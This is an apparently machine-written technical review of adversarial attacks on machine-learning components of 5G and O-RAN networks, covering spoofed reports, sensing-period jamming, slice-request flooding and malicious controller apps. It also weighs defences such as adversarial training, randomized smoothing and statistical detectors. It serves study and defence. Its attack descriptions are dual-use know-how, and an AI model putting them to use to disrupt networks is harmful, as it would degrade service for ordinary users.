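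| Network | Beams | Shift | Over the limit, crafted shift | Over the limit, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Maximum strength | 42 cm | 46% | 2% |
| Small | Interference suppression | 28 cm | 63% | 7% |
| Large | Maximum strength | 28 cm | 85% | 9% |
| Large | Interference suppression | 28 cm | 90% | 8% |

These attacks assume full knowledge of the network. Manoj and colleagues computed 28 cm shifts on the small network and applied them to the large one. With maximum-strength beams, 25 percent of outputs went over the limit. With interference suppression, 9 percent did, the same as for random shifts.

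A station could easily catch this failure by adding up five numbers, and correct it by scaling them all down if the total is over the limit. Manoj and colleagues did not measure how far the totals exceeded the limit or the effect on data rates, so it is unclear how much damage would remain after the correction.

The shifts are also small compared with the error in a phone's satellite position, which is usually several metres. With maximum-strength beams, random shifts of 28 cm pushed the large network over the limit in 9 percent of cases, and random shifts of 57 cm did so in 22 percent. A model this sensitive would probably fail often even without an attacker.

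The simulated attacker can change the reported positions of all 20 users, which Manoj and colleagues suggest it could do by spoofing satellite signals near them. A single dishonest phone controls only two of the 40 coordinates. If the network were linear and every coordinate mattered equally, that phone would have to shift its reported position 20 times as far, or about 5.6 m, to have the same effect. A station would struggle to notice an error that small.

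Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues later made the attack more practical with universal perturbations, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (2021). These succeeded in up to 60 percent of cases when the attacker knew the model and up to 40 percent when it did not. Two later papers studied defences. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) examined adversarial training, and *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) proposed a network that cleans the inputs before they reach the power allocation model.

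*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2021) simulates a model that allocates transmit power. Its last layer divides up a fixed total, so the model cannot exceed the power limit. The model takes as input every user's channel gain (the fraction of the transmitted power that arrives) on every subcarrier, and allocates power to maximize the slowest user's data rate. The attacker is either a phone that reports false gains or an outsider who interferes with the pilot signals.

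With four subcarriers and three users, the model gave the slowest user 94.45 percent of the best possible rate. Changing one phone's gains by up to 10 percent of their total reduced this to 87.77 percent. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker's estimates of the gains were wrong by up to 20 percent, leaving the slowest user with 87.84 percent.

Some of this loss would occur without a neural network. Suppose two users have equal channels on separate subcarriers, and a station uses exact equations to give them equal rates. With a total power of 10, a gain of 1 and noise of 1, each gets a power of 5 and a rate of $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits. If one phone reports a gain of 0.5, the station gives it two thirds of the power to compensate, and the honest user's rate falls by 18 percent. A reported gain of 0.9 lowers the honest user's rate by 2.5 percent. The dishonest phone does not benefit,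 because the station sends to it at the rate that the weaker channel it reported could carry.

Kim and colleagues did not test a station that uses exact equations. They found that lowering all the gains by the same proportion did much less harm than their attack, so the choice of which gains to change mattered. But the model's ordinary errors could do more harm than this attack. With 20 subcarriers and no attack, the model gave the slowest user only 83.73 percent of the best rate.

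### Beams

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction in 5G* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attack on a neural network in a phone rather than in the base station. A simulated station has 24 narrow beams, each about 15 degrees wide, and sends pilot signals on 12 of them. The phone measures the strength of these 12, and the neural network predicts the best of all 24. The attacker interferes with the pilots and knows both the neural network and the exact signal strengths the phone receives.

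Crafted perturbations considerably reduced the network's accuracy when their power was between 0.01 and 1 percent of the received signal's (a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −40 to −20 dB). Gaussian or uniform noise of the same power did much less, but at higher powers the difference largely disappeared. A second attack was designed to make the phone choose one of the worst beams, which does more harm than a merely suboptimal choice. It worked better when the attacker knew the true ranking of the beams than when the attacker had to infer it from the network's outputs.

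An attacker might not be able to exploit this weakness over the air. Adding 1 percent to a signal's power raises its strength by only 0.04 dB, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that typical hardware cannot resolve some of the changes they tested. If the model runs in the base station, the phone also rounds the beam strengths it reports to steps of 1 or 2 dB under 5G, which would erase most perturbations this small. The simulated attack also changes the measured strengths directly and can lower or raise them. To lower a strength over the air, an attacker would have to cancel part of the station's wave, which requires control of the phase.

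A dishonest phone could report false signal strengths to a model in the base station, and rounding the reported values would not stop it. But the station would use the wrong beam for that phone, so the attacker would mainly harm its own connection. To give someone else a bad beam, an attacker has to interfere with that person's measurements or take over their phone.

### Requests for network slices

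A user can also abuse a model that allocates resources by requesting resources it does not need. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulates a station that divides 11 blocks of spectrum among requests from three users. Each request has a priority from 1 to 5 and a deadline. The station uses reinforcement learning to decide which requests to accept, and its reward is the total priority of the requests it serves.

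The attacker sends as many requests as one ordinary user and gives all of them the highest priority. It too uses reinforcement learning, to decide how many blocks to request based on how many are free. A very large request might fail, and a very small one would leave room for other users.

Over 1,000 time slots, the score from genuine requests fell from 1,783 to 523. The total score rose to 2,593 because the station counted the fake requests as successes. An operator who watched only the total would think the network had improved.

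Shi and Sagduyu also attacked stations that follow simple rules, which makes it possible to see how much the learning contributed:

| How the station chooses requests | Genuine score, no attack | Genuine score, attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1,783 | 523 | 29% |
| Highest score at this moment | 1,422 | 653 | 46% |
| First come, first served | 1,416 | 429 | 30% |
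| At random | 1,318 | 483 | 37% |

All four methods failed badly, including the two that ignore priority. The learned method also had a weakness of its own, and fell from first place to second. Shi and Sagduyu explain that it considers future rewards, so it tends to reject a genuine request of modest priority when more valuable ones may follow. The attacker keeps supplying requests that look more valuable.

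The attacker's learning added little. Fake requests for just one block each cut the genuine score to 614, so most of the damage came from the flood of high-priority requests. When the attacker chose priorities at random to look less suspicious, the genuine score fell only to 1,161. The attack weakened as more people used the network, and with 50 users the station kept 54 percent of its genuine score.

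In the simulation, the attacker sends a request in every other 0.23-millisecond slot, or about 2,200 a second, and chooses each request's priority. In a real network, the operator can limit both the rate and the priority, because a subscription determines which slices a phone may use.

In a related simulation from *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker jammed selected blocks so that accepted requests failed, which misled the station's learning algorithm. This did much more harm than jamming random blocks with the same limited energy.

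### Imitating a device

A station might try to refuse fake requests by recognising each device's radio signal. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) simulates such a check and an attacker who imitates an approved phone. The attacker trains a generator in one radio against a discriminator in another radio until the imitation is good.

The imitations passed the check 60.6 percent of the time when the phone's signal was 3 dB weaker than the noise, and 90 percent of the time when it was 3 dB stronger. These figures exaggerate the threat to a real fingerprinting system, because Sagduyu and colleagues trained the classifier only to separate the phone's signals from random ones. It could have done so by learning what any 5G signal looks like, so another ordinary phone might have passed too. Restuccia and colleagues ran a more demanding test,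 in which their network had to tell apart real radios of the same model.

The attacker's second radio would also have to be close to the station's antenna to judge how the imitation looks there, because the station receives it through the attacker's channel. Even a perfect imitation would not give the attacker the secret key in the victim's SIM card, so the attack matters only where an operator relies on the signal's fingerprint for access.

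### Making a free channel look busy

In the United States, 5G networks share the band from 3,550 to 3,700 MHz with radars, which have priority. Sensors detect radar signals, and a database tells base stations which channels to avoid. For their second attack, Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi simulated a sensor with a neural network that reads 200 measurements of signal strength. Without an attacker, it recognised every free channel and 94.4 percent of the busy ones.

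The attacker cannot see the sensor's decisions, so it listens for the phone's acknowledgements, which show that a transmission got through. It uses these and its own measurements to train a neural network to predict when the station is about to transmit successfully. It then sends a short signal while the sensor is listening, so the sensor falsely detects a radar and the station does not transmit.

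Interference during sensing reduced the station's throughput by 100 percent. Jamming the data with the same energy reduced it by only 19 percent, because sending data takes nine times as long as sensing in this simulation. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) found a similar difference in an earlier simulation of a general shared channel. Interference during sensing reduced throughput from 98.96 to 3.13 percent of the ideal, while the same energy spent on jamming data reduced it to 41.67 percent.

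The attack works because the sensing period is short, and it doesn't rely on an unusual weakness in the targeted neural network. The attacker's signal has no special shape, and a simple detector that compares received power with a threshold would also misclassify it as another transmitter. The attacker uses its own neural network to choose when to transmit, which saves energy.

In the 2019 simulation, the attacker could also interfere while the station was collecting data to retrain its model. Throughput then fell to 87.27 percent and stayed there after the attacker stopped. The loss is small, but an operator would find no interference to explain it.

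These attacks deny spectrum to 5G users without endangering the radars. Hiding a radar so that the station transmits over it would be more serious and probably much harder. The attacker would have to cancel the radar's signal at the sensor or disguise it as something else, and neither simulation tested this.

### Handovers

A phone influences handovers less directly, because several programs process its measurements before the network acts. In open radio access networks (O-RAN), different companies can supply the applications that run on the network's controller. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) studies four such applications that together decide which cell should serve each phone.

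The first collects measurements from phones and cells. The second checks every 10 milliseconds for phones whose connection seems unusually poor. For each such phone, the third predicts the quality that neighbouring cells would offer, and the fourth decides whether to move the phone to one of them.

Habler and colleagues describe a malicious phone that has a good connection but makes it look poor. The phone changes its signal, checks whether the network has moved it to another cell, and repeats this until it has. The attacker needs to know what the network's applications are for, but not how they work inside. Many such phones could use up the controller's resources with needless handovers and flood the operator with false alerts.

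The researchers carried out only part of this plan because the open-source software had no working quality predictor at the time and could only process a fixed set of simulated data. They instead attacked one model offline, with no phone transmitting or changing cell. The model was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that rates a signal as excellent, good, average or poor.

The method, HopSkipJump, needs only the model's final ratings. It starts with one signal that the model rates as poor and one that it rates as excellent, and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. Suppose signal-to-noise ratio were the only measurement, and the two signals started at 0 and 20 dB. If the model rates 10 dB as poor and 15 dB as excellent, the boundary lies between them, so the next test is at 12.5 dB. Ten tests locate the boundary to within about 0.02 dB. With many measurements, the method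 also tests points near the boundary to estimate which way it slopes, then moves along it towards the excellent signal. In the published example, it found a signal that the model rated as poor but that was excellent by the experts' thresholds.

This search would be much harder for a real phone. Habler and colleagues took both starting signals from the model's training data, which an outsider would not have. The phone also can't detect the model's rating, only whether it has changed cell, and the network may leave a phone rated "poor" in place because no neighbouring cell is better. A phone can falsify the signal strength and quality it reports and change how much data it sends, but it can't falsify the times or the cell's total traffic, which the network records.

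A user who just wants to change cells can more easily have the phone falsely report that a neighbouring cell is stronger, because the traditional rule moves a phone to the cell it receives most strongly. Crafted measurements are useful mainly as a disguise, since an operator who checked them against ordinary thresholds would see a healthy connection.

Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) attacked traffic steering that uses reinforcement learning. In *Rogue Cell*, they report that crafted changes to phones' measurements reduced coverage by up to 50 percent, compared with up to 25 percent for jamming. This is better evidence that false measurements can affect handovers, but it does not show that one phone could make all the necessary changes.

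### Attackers inside the network

Newer O-RAN experiments have tested more of the control system, but their attackers are not ordinary users. In *Rogue Cell*, the attacker is a cell whose operator earns money for each phone it serves. The cell trains a substitute for the quality predictor and uses HopSkipJump to alter the measurements it reports about itself, so that the predictor predicts better service than the cell really offers.

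Aizikovich and colleagues connected real O-RAN controller software to a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones. The controller's decisions changed the simulated network, which then sent back new measurements. On average, the dishonest cell gained 248.5 percent more phones than it would have honestly, or about 3.5 times as many. Unlike Habler and colleagues' test, this one included actual handover decisions, though only for simulated phones.

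In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, the attacker is a malicious application on the controller. It might get there through a compromised supplier, and it can alter shared data if the operator has given it excessive permissions. It monitors the inputs and decisions of a second application that detects interference, and uses them to train a copy of that application's model. It then changes the stored data before the second application reads them.

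The attack's success depended heavily on how closely the copy resembled the original. At the middle of five tested perturbation strengths, the most effective copy reduced the detector's accuracy to 6 percent, while copies with four other designs left it between 50 and 81 percent. Because the controller must act within 10 milliseconds to a second, the attacker may not have time to compute a new perturbation for each input. Universal perturbations, which are reused across inputs, avoid this delay but were much less effective, leaving accuracy between 73 and 97 percent at the same strength. The attack also worked against models with common defences.

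| | Ordinary phone | Dishonest cell | Malicious application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | Its own signal, reports and traffic | Everything the cell reports about itself | Any stored data that its permissions cover |
| Can observe | Which cell serves it | Which phones the network assigns to it | The other model's inputs and decisions |
| Test | One model, offline | Simulated network with real controller software | Radio testbed and emulator |

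An ordinary user lacks the access that the two insider attacks require. A phone cannot rewrite a cell's reports to make the cell look more attractive, or read or edit the controller's database. It can influence the data only at their source, where its measurements mix with those of other phones and with the station's own records.

Earlier research shows the same division. Aizikovich and colleagues list eight previous studies of O-RAN attacks and defences, and the attacker is a phone in four of them. In three of those four, phones overload the network with traffic. The fourth is by Habler and colleagues.

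A customer who buys network data has more access than a user but less than an insider. O-RAN lets approved outside companies subscribe to live analytics about the radio network. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* describes an experiment in which such a subscriber passed the data to a jammer. The jammer then transmitted only when there was traffic to disrupt, and did about as much harm as an always-on jammer while using far less energy. The attack needed a subscription that a phone user would not have, but it did not require deceiving a model or breaking into the controller.

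## How much protection does training on attacks give?

Training a model on attacks reduces the damage they do, but it seldom restores normal performance. In the most thorough test so far, a simulation of channel reports, training halved the error under attack but still left it seven times as high as without an attack. The protection also depends on the designer's guess about what the attacker can do.

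### A minimum over a maximum

Where ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss small, adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each signal:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(r,t)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(r+\delta),\,t\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the designer chooses weights that minimize the highest loss an attacker can cause. At each training step, the designer runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked signals. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The model learns to withstand only the attacks that the method used in training can find.

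A radio attacker cannot choose $\delta$ freely, so a designer can put the radio channel inside the training problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{|v_k|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{H},T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(P(\mathbf{H}+T(v))),\,t\big)\Big]$$

As in RAFA, $\mathbf{H}$ is the user's channel, $v$ is the signal the attacker sends, $T$ covers the attacker's channel, phase, delay and noise, and $P$ is preprocessing. The model no longer has to withstand perturbations that the attacker's antennas cannot produce. The maximum is also now outside the average, because the attacker must pick one signal without seeing the user's channel.

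An attacker who cannot see the channel is weaker than one who can. Suppose the user has one of two equally likely channels. Signal A causes a loss of 10 on the first channel and 0 on the second, signal B does the reverse, and signal C causes a loss of 6 on both. An attacker who sees the channel can pick A or B to match it and cause a loss of 10 every time. Without that information, the best choice is C, which causes a loss of 6, because A and B each average 5. Training against the weaker attacker should reduce accuracy less, but it gives no assurance against someone with more antennas or better information.

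### How much FIRE recovered

To protect FIRE, the model that RAFA had attacked, Liu and colleagues trained it on attacks. They computed one perturbation for each batch of training channels, which gives the attacker more information than RAFA, which must use the same signal on every channel. Each batch received five such attacks with an amplitude limit of 10 percent of the average user channel. They then tested the model with a limit of 30 percent, at which RAFA's signal reaches the station with nearly six times the power.

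The attack lowered the undefended model's channel SNR from 17.79 to 10.16 dB, while the model trained on attacks kept an SNR of 14.09 dB. The undefended model's prediction error rose from 1.7 to 9.6 percent of the channel's power, compared with 3.9 percent for the trained model. Training therefore removed about 60 percent of the error under attack, even though the attack was much stronger than those used in training. The trained model's SNR was still just below the 15 dB minimum for multi-antenna transmission. The undefended model lost 7.63 dB, close to the 7.77 dB loss that RAFA caused in a simulator at the same limit, so this test was probably also a simulation.

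Liu and colleagues do not say whether they redesigned the attack against the trained model. They write that training makes it harder for RAFA to find successful attacks, which suggests that they ran the search again. If they reused the old perturbation, the 14.09 dB would overstate the protection. They also do not report the trained model's accuracy without an attack, which the defence may have reduced. Training time rose from about 5 to 125 minutes, though they expect tuning to shorten it.

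Magmaw later did more damage than RAFA to a copy of FIRE hardened with the same kind of training.

### Letting the attacker learn too

Researchers have to use an adaptive attack to measure how much protection a defence gives. They fix the defended model's weights and then optimise a new attack against it, as a determined attacker would. Zhai and colleagues tested their defence of learned channel reports this way.

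Their method, alternating adversarial training, keeps an attack generator running while the encoder and decoder learn. For each batch of channels, the generator takes two steps to increase the reconstruction error, and then the encoder and decoder take one step to reduce it. Every step uses fresh attacker channels and noise. The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\lambda R_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{attacked}}$$

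where each $R$ is an average reconstruction error and $\lambda$, normally 0.5, sets how much the error without an attack counts. The phone's conventional channel estimator stays as it was.

The table shows the simulated error at the base station when the attacker has a strong direct path to the phone and a PSR of −4 dB at the transmitters.

| Encoder and decoder | Attack | Error | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
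| Undefended | None | 8% | −10.83 |
| Undefended | Generator | 121% | 0.84 |
| Defended | The same generator | 44% | −3.55 |
| Defended | New generator | 59% | −2.31 |
| Defended | New fixed signal | 62% | −2.06 |

The defence appears to gain 4.4 dB against the old generator, but the gain falls to 3.15 dB against a new one. The last row comes from an attack that optimises a single signal directly instead of training a generator. The two kinds of new attack did similar damage, which makes it less likely that the defence had merely disrupted one search method.

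Zhai and colleagues repeated the comparison for three kinds of attacker channel and two power levels. The defence reduced the error under new generator attacks by 2.40 to 3.79 dB. It came closest to removing the attack's effect when the attack was weakest. With reflections only and a PSR of −4 dB, the error fell from 14.5 to 8.3 percent, about the same as without an attack or a defence. With a strong direct path and equal transmit energy, it fell from 291 to 137 percent, so assuming a channel of zero would still have been more accurate.

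The phone's data rate improved less than you would expect from these errors. At −4 dB with a strong direct path, the defence raised the rate under attack from 2.429 to 2.586 bit/s/Hz, recovering 18 percent of the rate lost to the attack. At 0 dB it recovered about a third.

The simulation also favors the defender, because Zhai and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each combination of attacker channel and power, and tested each pair only on the condition it was trained for. A network operator would not know the attacker's power or whether the attacker had a direct path. A pair trained for the wrong condition might protect less. The operator could not simply switch models at the base station, because the encoder runs in the phone.

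### Why noise and a fixed attack teach so little

Zhai and colleagues also compared several training methods, giving the encoder and decoder the same amount of training each time. They then optimised a new generator against each finished model, again with a strong direct path and a PSR of −4 dB:

| Extra training | Error under a new attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary signals only | 176% |
| Ordinary signals and random noise | 171% |
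| Ordinary signals and one fixed generator | 130% |
| Attacked signals only, generator keeps learning | 62% |
| Ordinary and attacked signals, generator keeps learning | 60% |

Training on noise hardly helped, probably because noise that is not aimed at the phone does little harm. If the training noise was not aimed, the encoder and decoder had almost nothing to correct during training. Noise aimed along the direct path would have been a harder test of this method, but the comparisons do not include it.

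A fixed generator produces harmful signals, but they share a learned pattern. The encoder and decoder can learn to discount that pattern while staying sensitive to others, which a new generator then exploits. When the generator keeps learning, it shifts to another weakness each time the model corrects one, so the model trains on a series of different attacks.

The first row also shows that extra training on ordinary signals lowered the error without an attack from 8 to 6 percent but raised the error under attack from 121 to 176 percent. In this simulation, a manufacturer who improved only normal accuracy would have made the system more vulnerable to attack.

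### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Most transmissions are not under attack, so even a small loss of normal accuracy affects far more traffic than the defence protects. When all models received the same amount of extra training, the undefended model had an error of 5.9 percent without an attack. The defended model's error without an attack was 9.4 percent when its training weighted ordinary and attacked signals equally, and 18.5 percent when it trained on attacked signals alone. Including ordinary signals avoided most of the loss in accuracy and, at this power, did not reduce robustness.

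At a PSR of 0 dB, training on attacked signals alone gave the lower error under attack (85 against 135 percent) but also the lower data rate (1.871 against 2.266 bit/s/Hz). This can happen because the error includes mistakes in the channel's overall strength, while a beam depends only on the channel's direction. Suppose the true channel is $(1, 0)$. A reconstruction of $(0.2, 0.2)$ has an error of 68 percent, and a beam based on it delivers half the ideal power. A reconstruction of $(2, 0.5)$ has an error of 125 percent but delivers 94 percent of the ideal power. Training only for low squared error may therefore produce a model whose reconstructions are weak and poorly aimed.

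When the attacker had no direct path, the defence barely raised the error when there was no attack. At 0 dB, that error was about 5 percent with or without the defence.

### Other models and other attackers

In *Adversarial Training for Jamming-Robust Channel Estimation in OFDM Systems*, Mendonça, Diniz and colleagues (2024) trained the channel estimator itself. Their estimator divides the received pilots by the known ones and passes the result through a small neural network with one hidden layer. They considered random noise, a perturbation placed directly at the network's input, and a version of that perturbation that a jammer sends over the air. Two listening devices near the transmitter help the jammer by measuring a channel similar to the victim's.

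The attack takes a single step, called the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L\big)$$

The attack changes every input number by the same amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. If the gradient is $(0.3, -0.02)$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1)$. This needs only one gradient computation, so training on such perturbations takes little extra compute. In simulations, the training improved channel estimates under jamming. But a model can learn to resist this one-step attack and still fail against one that searches over many steps. Mendonça and colleagues leave timing errors and the difference between the measured and true channel to later work.

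Tests on Wi-Fi sensing show that the result depends heavily on the task. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes further trained their five types of network on perturbations 20 dB below the signal. They then attacked the networks digitally at 10 dB below the signal, using ten times the power and a longer search than in training. Activity recognition remained weak. The attack reduced average accuracy from 95.2 to 36.3 percent on laboratory data and from 84.4 to 9.0 percent on data from homes and offices. Accuracy under attack on the laboratory data had a standard deviation of 41 points between networks, so training protected some designs well and others hardly at all.

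In the same tests, person identification scored 99.9 and 98.5 percent under attack, but these figures probably count failed attacks rather than correct identifications. The attacks tried to make the network identify one chosen wrong person, and the first figure is higher than the 95.8 percent accuracy without an attack, which would make little sense if both counted correct answers. Against undefended networks, attacks of the same power succeeded only 11.4 percent of the time on laboratory data and 1.4 percent on the other dataset, so the training had little left to improve.

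*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, by Gajjar and colleagues, compares adversarial training with defensive distillation in open radio networks. Distillation trains a second model on the probabilities from a first model. For example, the second model might train on "80 percent interference, 20 percent clear" where the original label was simply "interference". Its outputs then change more gradually as the input changes, so the gradients that an attacker would follow are smaller.

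Neither distillation nor adversarial training stopped the attack by a malicious application on the controller. Distillation forced the attacker to increase the average size of the perturbation by only 0.05 on the researchers' scale. Adversarial training forced an increase of 0.16, to 0.35, which implies about 0.19 without a defence. Gajjar and colleagues believe that distillation failed because the attacker worked on a close copy of the target, so small gradients in the target did not hinder the attack.

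The adversarial training used 1,500 original samples and 10,500 attacked ones, prepared beforehand at seven strengths. For a second application, which switches cells off to save power, the defender generated the training attacks with the same substitute model as the attacker, but a real defender would not know which substitute to use. Like the fixed generator, a prepared set of attacks gives the model no practice against attacks that adapt to its training. A larger perturbation still helps the defender somewhat because it is easier to notice, but transmit power does not limit a controller application that can overwrite stored data.

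*A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) found a similar limit in simulations of models that infer the direction of an incoming signal. Adversarial training, distillation and a network that cleans the input all lost accuracy once the perturbations were larger than those in training. A conventional statistical test, which has no trained weights, stayed accurate throughout.

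### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may always turn up. Randomized smoothing can give one. The designer trains a classifier on noisy copies of its inputs. In operation, the receiver adds fresh random noise to each input many times, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each number and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, no perturbation shorter than

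$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change that answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $p$ at 84 percent the radius is $\sigma$, with 99 percent it is $2.33\sigma$, and with 50 percent it is zero. The guarantee works because a short perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the cloud stays where it was.

Kim and colleagues trained their modulation classifier on noisy copies of its training examples because adversarial training would require the receiver to know what kind of attack to expect. In simulation, a little noise improved accuracy at every attack power they tried. Part of that gain may have come from the extra data rather than from protection against attacks, since the classifier had more weights than original training examples. Stronger noise helped against strong perturbations but made the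 classifier less accurate against weak ones.

In operation, the classifier labeled 20 noisy copies of each signal, counted each label as a vote, and abstained unless the vote was clear at 95 percent confidence. One attacked 64-QAM signal received 14 votes for the correct type and 6 for 16-QAM. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 11.5 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent limit, so the classifier abstained even though the majority was right. Fifteen correct votes would have been enough. Another attacked signal received all 20 votes for the correct type.

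Even a unanimous vote may guarantee only a small radius. If all 20 votes out of 20 agree, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that $p$ is at least 86 percent, which gives a radius of about $1.1\sigma$. The guarantee therefore covers perturbations with an energy of up to $1.2\sigma^2$. The classifier reads 128 complex samples, or 256 numbers, so the added noise has an average energy of $256\sigma^2$, and the perturbations covered have less than half a percent of that energy.

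More votes help only to a point. Even if the receiver could establish that $p$ is 99 percent, the guarantee would cover only perturbations at least 17 dB weaker than the noise. To guarantee an answer against an attack 10 dB below the signal, the receiver would have to add noise almost five times as strong as the signal and still classify 99 percent of the copies the same way. Inputs with more numbers need even stronger noise, because the noise is added to every number while the guarantee limits the total perturbation across all of them.

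The Wi-Fi benchmark shows that such a certificate does not give general protection. With smoothing, the activity recognisers had a certified accuracy of 82.1 percent on laboratory data, but an attack 10 dB below the signal reduced their accuracy to 28.6 percent. On data from homes and offices, the figures were 39.1 and 22.5 percent. These results are consistent only if the attack exceeded the certified radius, which averaged 0.59 on the laboratory data. If that radius refers to the normalised inputs, a typical laboratory input of 85,500 numbers has a Euclidean length of about 290, and the attack was over 150 times as long as the radius. The certificate would then cover only perturbations at least about 54 dB below the signal.

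Within its radius, though, the guarantee suits radio well. It covers every perturbation of limited energy, whatever its phase, timing or direction, so the designer does not have to model the attacker's channel. Other limits remain:

- It promises a stable answer, which may be wrong. Twenty votes for the wrong modulation would also earn a certificate.
- It applies to the numbers that enter the classifier. An attacker's signal can also make the receiver lower its gain or misjudge the timing, which changes the whole input, so a limit on transmitted power does not translate directly into a limit on $\delta$.
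- In this form it works for models that choose among classes. A channel estimator or CSI decoder has no single answer to vote on.

An attacker can also leave the certified region just by transmitting more power.

### What the defences cost in time and energy

*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much electricity one defence against false training data uses. The defence splits the training data into parts, trains a separate network on each, and lets the networks vote, so an attacker who corrupts a few examples influences only a few votes. The figures are for this defence on ordinary photographs, so they are weak evidence about adversarial training on radio signals.

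With 500 parts, the computer used over 200 watt-hours more than with 15, an increase of more than 10 percent. The system was no better overall for using more energy. Accuracy was about 50 percent with 500 parts, because each network had so little data to learn from, and above 80 percent with 15. The share of corrupted data had no clear effect on energy use. Losada and colleagues add that an attacker could use a defence's pattern of power use to identify which defence is running.

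The energy used by adversarial training can only be estimated roughly, from training times. FIRE's defence added two hours, in which a graphics card drawing 200 watts would use 0.4 kilowatt-hours. This is trivial for one model, but an operator that retrains for each site, or for each kind of attacker as Zhai and colleagues did, uses that energy each time. The trained model needs no more computation to run than before, which is why Gajjar and colleagues considered only adversarial training and distillation for controllers with tight deadlines.

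Randomized smoothing, by contrast, takes fairly little computation to train, but using 20 votes multiplies the computation for every input by 20 for as long as the station operates. A model as fast as FIRE, which takes 0.3 milliseconds per prediction, would need 6 milliseconds to compute the votes one after another, while the channel of a user in a vehicle can change within 2.5 milliseconds. Parallel hardware could shorten the delay, but the station would still have to do all 20 computations.

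## Can the network detect, remove or contain a crafted signal?

A base station with enough antennas can remove a strong signal that arrives from one direction. In a laboratory, a station's records revealed a connected device that broke the rules on power or timing. A weak signal from a transmitter that never joins the network is harder to detect, because the station keeps no records about it. Switching from the neural network to a conventional method helps only when the neural network makes the damage worse, and many crafted signals would mislead the conventional method too.

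All these defences leave the model's weights alone, so an operator can combine them with adversarial training.

### Statistical tests on signals and reports

*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) proposed two early detectors for a classifier that distinguishes four types of modulation. The first uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power, which differs between modulation types. Distance weakens the peak and the average by the same factor, so it does not change the ratio.

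The detector compares a batch of received signals with a batch of known, ordinary ones. For every possible ratio $r$, it computes the share of each batch that lies below $r$, and then takes the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D=\max_r\,|F_1(r)-F_2(r)|$$

This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If both batches were ordinary and held 50 signals each, a gap of 0.3 would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. With 200 in each, a gap that size would arise about three times in 100 million. An attacker who altered only one signal in ten would shrink the gap to about 0.03, and the detector would need 100 times as many signals for the same confidence.

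Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tried this on simulated signals they had altered with the one-step gradient sign attack. With batches of 50, the test clearly detected the attack on the three simpler modulations but missed it on 16-QAM, where a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance 24 percent of the time. With batches of 200, this figure fell to 1.4 percent. Batches of 50 also produced what would normally count as a false alarm, when two batches of ordinary signals of the simplest type differed by an amount that would arise by chance only 0.4 percent of the time.

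The ratio would probably be less useful for detecting a perturbation in an OFDM signal. OFDM adds many subcarriers together, so the wave resembles random noise and has high peaks with or without a perturbation.

The second detector uses the probabilities that the classifier outputs. A trained classifier usually gives nearly all the probability to one type, for example 98, 1 and 1 percent. After the attack, the probabilities were more often spread out, for example 50, 40 and 10 percent. The same test on this spread separated attacked from ordinary signals for all four modulations, even in batches of 50.

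An informed attacker can easily get around the output test by taking more steps. The one-step attack often leaves a signal close to the boundary between two types, where the classifier has low confidence. More steps can push the signal well past the boundary, until the classifier has high confidence in the wrong answer. *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019) adds that the test will probably behave differently over the air, because the radio channel also shifts the outputs of a classifier trained on clean signals.

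Later attackers have trained directly against detectors. Bahramali and colleagues trained a generator to produce perturbations that resemble noise. A detector trained to recognise the Magmaw attack did little better than guessing. *Intelligent Disruption* treats undetectability as a goal of the attack, alongside damage.

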